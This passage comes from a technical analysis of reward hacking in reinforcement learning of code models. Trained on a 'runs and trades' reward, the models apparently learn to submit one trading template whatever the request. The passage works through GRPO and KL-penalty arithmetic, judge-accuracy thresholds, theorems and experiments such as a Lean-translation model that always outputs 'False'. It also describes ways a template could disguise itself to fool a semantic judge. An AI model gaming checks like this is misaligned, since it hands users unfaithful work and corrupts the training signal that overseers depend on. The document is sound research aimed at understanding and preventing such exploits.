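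If the penalty was active in the runs that Khoroshilov and colleagues describe, something else must have contributed. One possible cause is that faithful attempts at some requests almost never pass. If the starting model answers a request for the Snap strategy with the template 1% of the time and with a working faithful program only 0.01% of the time, the same formula gives the template 99% of the probability. With a mixed set of requests, the optimal policy would do the easy tasks properly and submit the template for the hard ones. Repeating the template for nearly every request would be optimal only if the starting model failed at nearly all of them.

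When the penalty is weak or absent, little discourages the policy from ignoring the request. In the RSI example with $\beta = 0.04$, the optimum scores 0.95 after the penalty and a policy that always submits the crossover scores 0.82. With $\beta = 0.001$, the two scores differ by only 0.003. With $\beta = 0$, they tie, and the sampling and updates determine which of the tied policies the run ends up with. Many runs omit the penalty in this way, and *AgentMath* (2025) does so to encourage exploration.

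A weak penalty also magnifies the effect of small differences in reliability. Suppose the trainer draws price histories at random, and the template trades on all of them while a correct RSI program trades on 99%, so their average rewards differ by 0.01. At the optimum, the ratio of the template's probability to the RSI program's is 1.28 times its starting value when $\beta = 0.04$, and about 22,000 times when $\beta = 0.001$.

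The model may also be unable to reach the optimum, which gives the working RSI programs nearly all the probability and the broken ones almost none. A model that does not know Backtrader well enough cannot avoid writing broken programs. Dymetman argues that in such cases a weak penalty pushes training towards a few easily learned outputs, because memorising one passing text is much easier than reproducing the starting model's whole range of passing texts.

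Dymetman illustrates this with a model that writes sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence passes if its first and last symbols match, but the model chooses each symbol based only on the one before it. At $\beta = 0.2$, 97% of its output consisted of the three sequences that repeat one symbol. At $\beta = 0.1$, a single sequence, 000, made up 97%. He calls the argument a qualitative prediction, not a formal guarantee.

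For trading code, the extreme case is a model that cannot improve its faithful programs at all and can only choose how often to attempt them. The choice is then between two strategies with unequal rewards: the template, which earns 1, and a faithful attempt, which earns $f$ on average. If the starting model uses the template with probability $\tau$, the same formula gives the odds of the template at the optimum as

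$$\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1-f}{\beta}\right).$$

With $\tau = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.04$, the template gets more than half of the probability whenever $f$ is below about 0.82. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves a related bound for whole strategies, using a KL penalty with its two distributions swapped. In the notation used here, the higher-reward strategy's share at the optimum is at least $1 - \beta(1-\tau)/(1-f)$. For the untrained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the share of programs that trade is $f = 0.285$, so the template's share would be at least 94%.

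The two calculations differ in what they assume the model can learn. If it can learn to write only working programs, then at the penalised optimum it mostly follows every request for which the starting model wrote working, faithful programs more often than it wrote the template. If it can learn only when to give up on a request, it ends up mostly writing the template. Real training falls somewhere between these cases, depending on the model and the length of the run.

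A stronger penalty would keep the policy closer to its starting behaviour, but it can also limit learning. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested six values of $\beta$ between 0.001 and 0.3 on a model with half a billion weights. In a planning task, the penalty preserved varied solutions at 0.3, and the model solved 82.5% of problems at least once in eight tries. In a mathematics task, the same setting yielded only 20.7% on that measure, compared with 81.6% for a method that replayed earlier correct solutions without the penalty.

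*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reaches a compatible theoretical conclusion, that the penalty preserves variety when the starting model is capable but may hinder learning when it is weak. This is a problem for trading code because weak models can increase their reward the most by using a template.

### Stronger models should feel less pull

An experiment could test the derivation's prediction that the template's gains in average reward and in GRPO advantage both shrink as faithful attempts succeed more often. The gain in average reward is $1-f$, and the gain in advantage is about $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$ while templates are still rare.

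The table applies both results to models from the previous section, using each model's share of trading programs as a stand-in for $f$. The last two columns assume a model that can choose only between the two strategies and starts out using the template 1% of the time. They give the template's share at the optimum, in percent.

| Model | Programs that trade, % | Gap in advantage | Template's share, $\beta = 0.04$ | Template's share, $\beta = 0.1$ |
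|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.7 | 2.51 | over 99.9 | 98.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 28.5 | 1.58 | over 99.9 | 92.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50.0 | 1.00 | over 99.9 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B after fine-tuning | 60.0 | 0.82 | 99.6 | 35.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.0 | 0.62 | 91.7 | 14.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.2 | 0.54 | 75.1 | 9.0 |

These figures are calculated, not measured, and their direction is more trustworthy than the exact shares, which depend heavily on the assumed 1%. At $\beta = 0.04$, even the strongest model in the table would mostly use the template if it could not improve its programs. A strong model probably can improve them, since it often avoids the mistakes that remain.

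The table also suggests supervised fine-tuning on pairs of requests and programs as a precaution. This more than doubled the Qwen model's trading share and would by itself cut the template's initial gap in advantage by about half. Letting the model correct its errors before the trainer scores its program should have a similar effect. With up to ten attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a trading program on every task in the benchmark, so a template would gain nothing, but Qwen3-1.7B did so on only 26.5% of tasks.

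One average per model hides the variation between requests. Claude Opus 4.6 may pass nearly always on monthly calendar strategies but rarely on minute-by-minute strategies with several filters, where the incentive to use the template remains just as strong. Khoroshilov and colleagues also found that models often have more trouble with vague, conversational descriptions than with precise ones, even when the precise strategy is more complicated. A strong model would therefore probably begin using the exploit as a fallback for hard or vague requests. This would be harder to notice than using it for every request, because most outputs would still be real attempts.

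*Kevin*'s explanation of reward hacking in a small model supports the same prediction, but the trading runs cannot test it because their model is unnamed. A proper test would train a weak and a strong model on the same requests and price data, with the same settings, and record how often each submits a near-copy of one program. The prediction also covers only exploits that need no skill. A stronger model has less reason to fall back on a template, but it may be better able to find flaws in the backtest that a weak one would miss.

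### What the general theorems add

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when raising a proxy can lower the true reward. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the average total rewards that a policy earns under each function. One such pair is enough, and the previous section supplied one: the untrained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and a policy that always submits the crossover. The second policy earns more technical reward and less judged reward than the first, so the two rewards are hackable on any set that contains both policies.

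The technical and judged rewards can rank two policies in opposite orders when averaged over requests. They never rank two programs for the same request in opposite orders, because any program with a judged reward of 1 also has a technical reward of 1. Suppose there are two equally common requests, neither of which asks for a crossover. A policy that solves one and crashes on the other averages 0.5 on both rewards. A policy that submits the crossover for both averages 1 on the technical reward and 0 on the judged reward. If the first policy solved both requests, both policies would average 1 on the technical reward, and the rewards would no longer rank them in opposite orders.

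"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that if a set of policies contains an open set, any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on it are also equivalent on it. A set is open if, for each policy in it, it also contains every policy with close enough action probabilities. A reward is trivial if all policies earn the same, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies identically. Over a set that contains an open set, a non-trivial proxy is therefore completely safe only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. The result also applies to the set of all policies whose proxy reward is within a fixed distance of the maximum, so considering only high-scoring policies does not remove this restriction.

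The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Code generation fits if the state is the request plus the text written so far, each action adds one token, and length is limited. The open-set condition is more doubtful, because a language model with a fixed number of weights can produce only a small subset of all possible policies, and that subset may not contain an open set. This doubt hardly matters for the trading reward, because the pair of policies above shows directly that the exploit is possible.

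Skalse and colleagues also give a more hopeful result for finite sets of policies. They claim that for any true reward, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable and not equivalent to that reward, provided that at least two policies in the set differ in their visit counts (how often each policy is expected to take each action in each state). *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof also requires that the visit counts not all lie on one line. The corrected theorem guarantees that such a proxy exists, but it does not show that the technical reward is one.

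The 2026 paper also extends the negative result from rewards to simulated environments, where one policy can outperform another in the simulator but do worse in reality. A backtest is a simulator, so its flaws could cause exploits of this kind. The template, however, would earn the same reward even in a perfect simulation of the market, because the reward checks only that the program runs and trades, not whether it follows the request.

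A hackable reward can be exploited, but Skalse and colleagues stress that this is far from a guarantee that training will find an exploit. The same limit applies to the definition that Laidlaw and colleagues use, under which a proxy is hackable if an optimal policy for it earns less true reward than the base policy. The technical reward meets that definition, since always submitting a working template is optimal. Programming every request faithfully and without error is also optimal, as long as every correct program trades. Whether a training run approaches the template policy or the faithful one depends on the failures, the penalty and the feedback described above.

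*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies proxies that reward a step on the way to a goal. In its example, an agent can stay in an intermediate state or move on to the real goal, and even a small reward for the intermediate state can make staying there the best policy under the proxy. Running and trading are likewise steps towards a faithful program, and the technical reward depends only on those steps. The paper's theorem does not apply directly, because it requires that an agent can keep collecting reward by staying where it is, whereas a trading program receives one reward at the end.

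*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses proxies that leave out part of what a person wants. It describes the world by $L$ attributes, each with a lower bound. The person's utility is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. A constraint function, also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, must not exceed zero. This limits resources, so more of one attribute eventually requires less of another. A robot maximises a proxy that is also continuous and strictly increasing but depends on fewer than $L$ attributes.

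Their first theorem shows that if the state of the world converges under this optimisation, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lower bound. Otherwise the robot could still give up a little of a missing attribute to gain more of a rewarded one. Their second theorem shows that optimisation can cause unlimited harm if and only if, for every $u$, the set of feasible states with utility of at least $u$ is closed and bounded. Unlimited harm here means that for every $u$, every such proxy and every missing attribute, optimisation ends with utility no higher than $u$, provided that the missing attribute's lower bound is low enough.

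Most of these assumptions fail for the technical reward. The score is either 0 or 1, so it is neither continuous nor strictly increasing, and a second trade earns nothing extra. The harm is also bounded, because no program can score below 0 under the judged reward. Most importantly, running and following the request don't compete for a limited resource, since a correct program usually does both.

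A model's limited skill creates the same kind of trade-off in the averages. In the notation used earlier, the share of programs that pass is $q + (1-q)f$, and the share that pass and are faithful attempts is $(1-q)f$. With $f = 0.285$, raising the template's share by ten percentage points raises the first share by 7.15 points and lowers the second by 2.85 points. Maximising the pass rate reduces the faithful share to zero, as in the first theorem. With $f = 1$, the pass rate is at its maximum whatever the template's share, so giving up faithfulness would not raise it.

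## How a semantic check changes what training rewards

A trainer can stop rewarding the template by switching to the judged reward, but can't make every faithful attempt succeed. Khoroshilov and colleagues say that this switch ended the exploit, and the arithmetic in the previous section can show when the switch should work.

### The eight programs under the judged reward

Suppose that, in the same group of eight programs for the RSI request, the judge accepts the two faithful programs that run and trade, and rejects both copies of the crossover. Two of the eight programs now earn a 1, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$.

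| Programs in the group | Number | Advantage, technical reward | Advantage, judged reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover template | 2 | +1 | −0.58 |
| Faithful attempt that runs and trades | 2 | +1 | +1.73 |
| Faithful attempt that crashes or never trades | 4 | −1 | −0.58 |

The six faithful attempts now have an average advantage of $(2 \times 1.73 - 4 \times 0.58)/6 = +0.19$, up from −0.33, while the templates average −0.58, down from +1. The update now also encourages, on balance, the line that computes the RSI, because the advantages of the six faithful attempts sum to +1.15 instead of −2.

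The template gets exactly the same advantage as a faithful attempt that crashes. Faithful attempts come out ahead only because some of them succeed.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove an identity that separates the size of the update from its direction. For rewards of 0 and 1, and leaving aside the KL penalty and the usual limits on step size, the GRPO update for one request is

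$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average gradients of the log-probability for rewarded and unrewarded programs. In the example, $\sigma$ falls only from 0.5 to 0.433. The judge's main effect is on the direction, because the templates move from the rewarded side to the unrewarded side.

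A single mistake by the judge can undo this. If it accepts one of the two templates, three programs receive a reward of 1, and the advantages become +1.29 for those three and −0.77 for the rest. The templates then average +0.26 and the faithful attempts −0.09, so this group's update favours the template again.

### Adding the verdict or requiring it

A trainer who has both scores could also add them. To compare the two designs, suppose faithful attempts pass at the rates Chernysh and colleagues measured for the untrained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a technical pass rate of $t = 0.285$ and a judged pass rate of $j = 0.278$. Suppose also that a template always trades and the judge accepts it 2% of the time.

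| Reward | Faithful attempts, average | Template, average |
|---|---|---|
| Technical reward alone | 0.285 | 1 |
| Technical reward plus judge's verdict | 0.563 | 1.02 |
| Both required | 0.278 | 0.02 |

The template still gets almost twice the reward of a faithful attempt when the two checks are summed, but about a fourteenth as much when both are required.

The sum in the table assumes that the judge sees only programs that trade, as in the benchmark. If the trainer instead showed the judge every program, a faithful attempt that crashed could earn a point for looking right. Faithful attempts would score higher than the template if the judge approved more than 73.5% of them from reading the code, but training would then reward programs that don't run.

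A heavier weight on the verdict also helps. If acceptance adds $\lambda$ points to the one point for trading, the template averages $1 + 0.02\lambda$ and faithful attempts average $t + j\lambda$, so the template loses when

$$\lambda > \frac{1-t}{j-0.02}.$$

The threshold is about 2.8 for the 35B model, 14.9 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.31 for Claude Opus 4.6. A plain sum would therefore be enough only for a strong model. A trainer would have to know the rates in advance to choose the weight, but they change during training. Requiring the program to pass both checks corresponds to letting $\lambda$ grow without limit, so the trainer has no weight to choose.

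The summed reward has the same weakness under GRPO, which scores each attempt relative to its group. In the running example, the templates earn 1, the successful faithful attempts 2 and the failed ones 0, with a mean of 0.75. The advantages are +0.30, +1.51 and −0.90, so the faithful attempts average −0.10, below the templates' +0.30. *CoRPO* (2025) argues that a failed answer should never receive a positive advantage, and notes that GRPO gives it one whenever the answer's reward exceeds a low group average.

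*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) compared adding the two parts of a reward with multiplying them on arithmetic puzzles. One part came from passing tests, which the model could do by rewriting them, because it returned a test file along with its solution. The other part came from a second network trained to tell the model's answers from demonstrations. Answers with rewritten tests could still earn reward when the parts were added, but multiplying them drove that reward towards zero once the second network detected the rewriting. On a bug-fixing task the choice made little difference, because fixes that resembled human edits tended to do well on both parts. The trading template is like the puzzle case because it gets full marks from one check and almost none from the other.

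*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) makes the same distinction for models that learn to write fast programs: a fast but wrong program gets no reward if correctness and speed are multiplied, but can get some if they are added. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training runs, recommends giving secondary rewards only when the answer is correct, instead of re-tuning the weights of a sum. It reports that this stopped the exploitation in its own runs.

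### The break-even condition

The assumed 2% acceptance rate could cover both requests that the template really fits and requests on which the judge is wrong. Separating them shows how accurate the judge has to be. Let

- $w$ be the share of price histories on which the template passes the technical checks;
- $m$ be the share of requests that the template really implements;
- $e$ be the judge's false acceptance rate for this template, on the requests it does not implement.

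Suppose the judge always accepts the template where it fits, and that whether it trades does not depend on the request. Its average judged reward is then $w\,[m + (1-m)e]$, and it earns less than a faithful attempt if

$$w\,[m + (1-m)\,e] < j.$$

Nobody has published $w$, $m$ or $e$ for the template in the training runs, so any values are assumptions. With $w = 1$ and $m = 0.02$, a false acceptance rate of 5% gives the template an average of 0.069, and a rate of 10% gives it 0.118. Both are far below the 35B model's judged pass rate of 0.278. Qwen3-1.7B's judged pass rate is 0.078, so the template would score slightly below it at 5% and above it at 10%.

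Solving for $e$ gives the largest false acceptance rate at which the template still loses, under the same assumptions about $w$ and $m$:

| Model | Judged pass rate, % | Highest tolerable $e$, % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.8 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.5 | 16.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 27.8 | 26.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.8 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B after fine-tuning | 58.2 | 57.3 |
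| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.8 | 75.3 |

A weak model therefore needs a much more accurate judge than a strong model does. If training on the judged reward goes well, $j$ rises and the margin widens.

The condition compares rewards, which can differ from program quality because the judge makes mistakes. The measured $j$ includes faulty RSI programs that the judge wrongly accepted and excludes correct ones that it wrongly rejected. A strict judge that rejects many correct programs can lower $j$ enough to favor the template, even if it also lowers $e$.

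An average over all requests can also hide an incentive to submit the template for the hard ones. Suppose a model's faithful attempts have a judged pass rate of 55% on half of the requests and 0.6% on the other half, and the judge accepts the template 5% of the time on the hard half. Attempting every request faithfully earns an average reward of 0.278, while attempting the easy requests and submitting the template for the hard ones earns $0.5 \times 0.55 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.30$. GRPO compares programs for the same request, so it can push the policy towards this mix even though the template earns less than faithful attempts when averaged over all requests.

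Slightly passing the break-even point is much less serious than using the technical reward. For Qwen3-1.7B with $e = 0.10$, the template's lead is 0.04, compared with 0.863 under the technical reward. If the template starts at 1% and the KL coefficient is $\beta = 0.04$, the earlier two-strategy formula gives the template a 2.7% share at the optimum, compared with over 99.9% under the technical reward. With $\beta = 0.001$, however, a lead of 0.04 is enough for the template to take over.

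The rate $e$ can also change during training, because the policy can change the template. A crossover that computes an RSI without using it, or has the thresholds 30 and 70 in a comment, makes the same trades as the plain crossover but may look more relevant to a judge that only reads the code. If the policy happens to write such a version and the judge accepts it more often, training will favour it. A judge that rejects the current template may therefore accept a later one.

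### When the judge accepts nothing

If the judge accepts none of the eight programs for a request, the group adds nothing to the update, so it doesn't move the policy away from templates. The policy may still become less likely to write them for this request, because it uses the same weights for other requests, where templates get less reward than programs that work.

If the judged pass rate on a request is $j$, all eight programs in a group fail with probability $(1-j)^8$. If all requests were equally hard, this would happen in about 7% of groups for the 35B model and 52% for Qwen3-1.7B. Real requests vary in difficulty, and the hard ones can go almost indefinitely without an update. If the model writes a working program for the Snap strategy once in 10,000 attempts, 99.9% of groups of eight and 99.4% of groups of 64 contain no working program.

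Bay and Yearick calculated how common such groups are, using Llama-3.1-8B's success rates over 64 attempts at each of 215,608 mathematics problems. With eight answers per group, 44% of groups would produce no update because the answers were all wrong or all right. With 64 answers per group, 17% still would. The model never solved 4% of the problems, and for those the estimated chance of an update is zero at any group size. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this a natural curriculum, because training concentrates on problems that the model sometimes solves. For a trading model, this also means that it gets the fewest corrections on the requests it is most likely to answer with a template.

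Rare successes do count for more. If the judge accepts one program in eight, that program gets an advantage of 2.65. In a simulation of 6,000 problems by Bay and Yearick, GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter to 0.99, compared with 0.88 for a version that does not divide by the standard deviation. The same weighting magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the one accepted program is a template, it gets 2.65 and the seven faithful attempts each get −0.38. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) also warns that dividing by the standard deviation can give a single answer disproportionate weight.

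A common way to restore the missing signal is partial credit. Suppose a program earns 1 if the judge accepts it, $c$ if it trades but the judge rejects it, and 0 otherwise. This is the weighted sum from before on a different scale, with $c = 1/(1+\lambda)$, so the template loses on average only if

$$c < \frac{j - 0.02}{(1-t) + (j-0.02)}.$$

The limit on partial credit $c$ is 0.27 for the 35B model and 0.06 for Qwen3-1.7B. Even below this limit, partial credit can bring the exploit back on the requests it is supposed to help. In a group with two templates that earn $c$ and six faithful attempts that crash and earn 0, the mean reward is $c/4$ and the standard deviation is $0.433c$, so $c$ cancels out of the advantages. The templates get +1.73 and the faithful attempts get −0.58, whether $c$ is 0.5 or 0.01. Without the division by the standard deviation, the advantages would be $0.75c$ and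 $-0.25c$, so a small credit would have a small effect.

The all-or-nothing reward therefore gives the policy no guidance on hard requests, and partial credit for trading guides it towards the template. The trainer could avoid some of this problem by making partial credit depend on the request, for example by giving a little to a program that runs and bases its entry rule on the requested indicator. A buggy RSI program would then score higher than the crossover, although a policy could exploit this credit too, by using the RSI in a condition that is always true.

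*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic reward checks, describes another compromise. One team used a model that scores individual reasoning steps, but consulted it only when every answer in a group had failed. This avoided the exploitation that occurred when that model supplied the whole reward.

*What Broke & Why* notes that requiring correctness works only if a meaningful share of answers is already correct. For harder tasks, it recommends supervised fine-tuning first, partial credit, or a curriculum that starts with easier problems. Fine-tuning looks like the safest of these for trading code because it raises $j$ without rewarding the template. At the fine-tuned Qwen model's pass rate of 58.2%, a request of average difficulty has about a 0.1% chance that all eight programs fail, though the hardest requests could still yield no passing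 programs.

### Theories of imperfect verifiers

Researchers call an automatic check of this kind a verifier, and its wrongful acceptances false positives. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse GRPO with a verifier that errs at random. It accepts correct answers at a true positive rate, TPR, and wrong answers at a false positive rate, FPR. The expected gap in advantage between a correct and a wrong answer is

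$$\frac{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\sigma}.$$

The theoretical model predicts that wrong answers die out if the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate, and that errors only slow this down. If the false positive rate is higher, it predicts that wrong answers take over. When a small model was trained on Python tasks with artificially corrupted rewards, its accuracy rose or fell as the theory predicts.

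The break-even condition has the same form. In a large group, the gap in advantage between a faithful attempt and the template is the difference between their average judged rewards, divided by $\sigma$. But the condition is much harder to meet. If a judge accepts 95% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones, Rad and colleagues' theory predicts successful learning by a wide margin, yet the template receives a higher average reward than Qwen3-1.7B's faithful attempts.

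The two results make different assumptions about what training can change. The theory assumes that training can shift probability directly from wrong programs to correct ones, which receive an average reward of 0.95. The break-even condition assumes that training changes only how often the policy attempts the request, and a faithful attempt by Qwen3-1.7B receives an average reward of 0.078 because most attempts fail. A model that is learning to write better programs falls between these two cases. The template may become more common at first, while its reward is above the policy's average, and then less common once enough faithful attempts succeed.

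Rad and colleagues also assume that the verifier accepts all wrong answers equally often. In that case, when TPR exceeds FPR, wrong answers become rarer and spread evenly over the different ways of being wrong. The technical reward doesn't meet this assumption, because it always accepts the template but never accepts a program that crashes. A policy can therefore concentrate its wrong answers on one template.

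In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested verifier errors that follow a pattern the policy can learn. They trained models on sums of decimal numbers and made the verifier accept any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model opened its answers with it and mostly kept calculating correctly, but its accuracy levelled off too early. When the word was "python", the model wrote code and then stated an arbitrary result, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Moderate random errors only delayed learning.

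They explain the difference by how common the rewarded behaviour is at the start, and by how answers that show it score against the rest under a perfect verifier. When the behaviour went with wrong answers, it led to collapse if it was common and tended to fade if it was rare. An answer that uses the template is wrong for any request other than a crossover. By this account, a judge that often accepts the template is most dangerous if the policy already writes it often, for example after earlier training on the technical reward.

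These experiments also show why $e$ has to be the false acceptance rate for the template itself. Suppose 1% of the programs that the untrained 35B model writes are templates, and the judge wrongly accepts 30% of those but no other wrong program. Its false acceptance rate across all wrong programs is then only about 0.4%. The template still earns an average reward of 0.314, more than the 0.278 for faithful attempts, but a test of the judge's accuracy on the untrained model's programs would hardly detect the problem.

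False positives do not always become more common during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied ordinary unit tests that let some wrong programs through. In three model families, the share of wrongly accepted programs did not increase, and in one it fell. Close to half of the undeserved reward in those runs still went to programs with real bugs. However, flaws in unit tests differ from task to task, so there is no single program a policy can learn that passes on every task.

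Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that whether a policy can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs. They also note that no theory like that of Rad and colleagues yet covers exploitable errors under GRPO. The break-even condition compares average rewards but does not predict how a training run will proceed, so it does not fill that gap.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, do analyse the course of training, but for exact gradient ascent on the average reward instead of GRPO. They divide answers into correct ones, wrongly accepted ones and rejected ones, and assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. Let $\bar{s}_G$, $\bar{s}_H$ and $\bar{s}_N$ be the directions in which a change of the weights makes each group more probable, and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This share grows exactly when

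$$(\bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G)\cdot(\bar{s}_G - \bar{s}_N) + q\,\lVert \bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G \rVert^2 > 0.$$

The second term is never negative, and for given directions it is larger when more of the accepted answers are wrong. In the eight-program example, $q$ is 0.5 because half of the programs that earn the technical reward are templates. An accurate judge brings $q$ close to 0, which almost removes the second term. The first term can still be positive if learning to write correct programs instead of rejected ones also favours the template over correct programs. This is conceivable here because such learning reinforces valid Backtrader calls, and the template consists entirely of them.

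In their simulations, correctness rose throughout training when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. It rose and then fell when the starting share was 30%, and fell from the beginning when it was 50%.

Moya and colleagues also prove that no procedure can reliably tell correct answers from wrongly accepted ones using only the verifier's rewards and the training record. Any two definitions of correctness that agree with the verifier on every rejected answer produce the same record. The semantic judge adds information that the technical reward lacks, but once its verdict is part of the reward, the same limit applies to the judge's false acceptances.

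They propose auditing some accepted answers with a more reliable check and using the results to correct the training update. They tested this on a small language model that had to replace digits according to rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. After ordinary GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers during training raised the share of correct answers to 95.2%. A trading version could audit a sample of accepted programs by comparing their trades with those of a program known to be correct.

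## Experiments that add or remove parts of the reward

In theory, a policy should drop the template once full reward also requires a judge to approve the code's meaning, if some faithful attempts succeed and the judge rarely accepts the template. The closest controlled test of this prediction comes from mathematics. In *FormaRL*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to translate mathematical statements into a formal language, and also trained it with each half of the reward removed.

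### One translation task, three rewards

Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A theorem must be stated in Lean before anyone can prove it there, and the model's task is to translate the statement from ordinary mathematical English. In place of a proof, the model writes `sorry`, which Lean accepts as a stand-in for any proof.

A translated statement earns a reward of 1 if the Lean compiler accepts it as valid code and a language model judges that it has exactly the same conditions and conclusion as the original. Otherwise it earns 0. The judged reward for trading code has the same form, with the backtest and the trade count in place of the compiler. Like those two checks, the compiler does not take the request as input.

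Huang and colleagues used GRPO with four answers per problem and no KL penalty. They trained on 859 problems without translations, of which 488 were mostly school-level and competition problems from the miniF2F collection and 371 were undergraduate problems from ProofNet. The table gives results on ProofNet as percentages of single attempts.

| Reward used in training | Compiles | Judge finds it consistent | Both |
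|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler check only | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Consistency check only | 0.27 | 74.66 | 0 |
| Both checks required | 35.58 | 57.14 | 26.15 |

With only the compiler check, the model quickly learned to write the same simple statement whatever the problem. In one output printed in the paper, it answers a problem about complex functions with a theorem that states only `False`, the proposition that is never true. The theorem can't be proved, but the compiler accepts it because `sorry` stands in for the proof.

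The theorem in that output is called `realPartConstantImpliesConstant`, which nearly fits the problem, though the problem was about the imaginary part. The meaning of a theorem's name doesn't affect whether Lean accepts it. If the model changed the name from problem to problem, a count of identical outputs would miss the collapse, even though every statement had the same content.

When the reward included only the consistency check, the model failed in the opposite way. It copied sentences from the original problem into its answers. The judge accepted about three quarters of these answers as faithful, but only one of the 371 compiled.

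When trained with both checks in the reward, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct passed both on 26.15% of ProofNet problems, up from 4.04% before training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is listed as the ablation's starting model, but this is probably a mistake, because the ablation's compile rate with the full reward is identical to the Coder model's. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct passed both checks on 1.62% of problems.

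### What the translation results add

Khoroshilov and colleagues wrote only that their model "tends to" repeat a template. The translation model repeated one in every output. These outputs all compiled, but none matched its problem. The full reward removed the template and also raised the share of successful translations more than sixfold. The trading report gives no such figure.

The conditions were close to the worst case in the earlier derivation. The untrained Coder model's output compiled on only 6.73% of ProofNet problems, so producing a statement that always compiles would raise the average reward by about 0.93, and training had no KL penalty to limit how far the policy could move.

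The easier miniF2F problems probably got training started despite the model's 4% success rate on ProofNet. If all ProofNet problems were equally hard, 85% of groups of four would contain no success and, with an all-or-nothing reward, contribute nothing to training. The untrained model passed both checks on 22.54% of miniF2F problems, which on the same assumption leaves only 36% of groups without a success. Another model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, did so badly at first that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 translated pairs before reinforcement learning.

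The experiment also illustrates why the false acceptance rate has to be measured on the template itself. The judge used in training wrongly accepted about 6.5% of ProofNet translations that a language model had deliberately altered, more than the untrained model's 4.04% success rate. A template accepted that often would have received more reward than faithful attempts. But the template `False` does not resemble any of the problems, and the judge never accepted it in the test.

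On textbook problems outside the training set, a model trained with a smaller, weaker judge wrote statements that compiled more often (28.5% against 18.6% with the larger judge), but a smaller share of those that compiled passed the consistency check (41% against 52%). Its overall success on single attempts was slightly higher, at 11.7% against 9.6%, though that comparison favours it because the same small model also did the grading.

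This evidence comes from a single ablation in another domain, with no repeated runs or training curves. ProofNet was part of the training set, so the 26.15% does not measure performance on new problems. No run included a KL penalty, so we can't tell whether one would have prevented the collapse. The exploit was also easier to find than in trading, because one word is enough for a Lean statement, while a trading template has to be a complete program that places an order.

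*BoT-GRPO* (2026) describes a case closer to trading code, in which a model writing web apps was rewarded only by a compiler and a linter, a program that flags likely errors without running the code. About 74% of the apps compiled, but they displayed a blank page. In the printed example, the model wrote a container, the heading "Crop Rotation Planner" and the start of a form, followed by meaningless words. The behaviour disappeared when a language model also read the code and rewarded accomplishing the task. A blank page is more like a program that never trades than like the crossover, so the technical reward's trade check would probably have caught the trading equivalent.

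Removing a degenerate answer still leaves ordinary mistakes. Su, Zhang and Lyu (2026), in *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization*, also trained a model to write Lean statements, with a reward of 0 for those that failed to compile and a judge's score between 0 and 1 for the rest. On problems from China's college entrance examination, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning raised the compile rate from 61.8% to 77.6% and the share of faithful translations from 41.0% to 51.4%. About a third of the compiling statements were unfaithful both before and after. The graded score may have contributed by giving partial credit to nearly faithful statements, such as 0.5 for one that left out one of the problem's conditions. The experiment varied the training data but not the reward, so it cannot separate this effect from the difficulty of the task.

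### Adding easy terms to a test score

Many designers add terms to a reward instead of requiring every check. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, tried this on ordinary programming problems, with two diffusion language models, which write a program by filling in masked text over many passes instead of from left to right. The main reward was the share of unit tests that a program passed. The added terms were:

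- format, which checks that the answer contains extractable code;
- syntax, which checks that the code parses;
- static checking, a score from Pylint, a tool that looks for likely errors and poor style;
- similarity to a reference solution.

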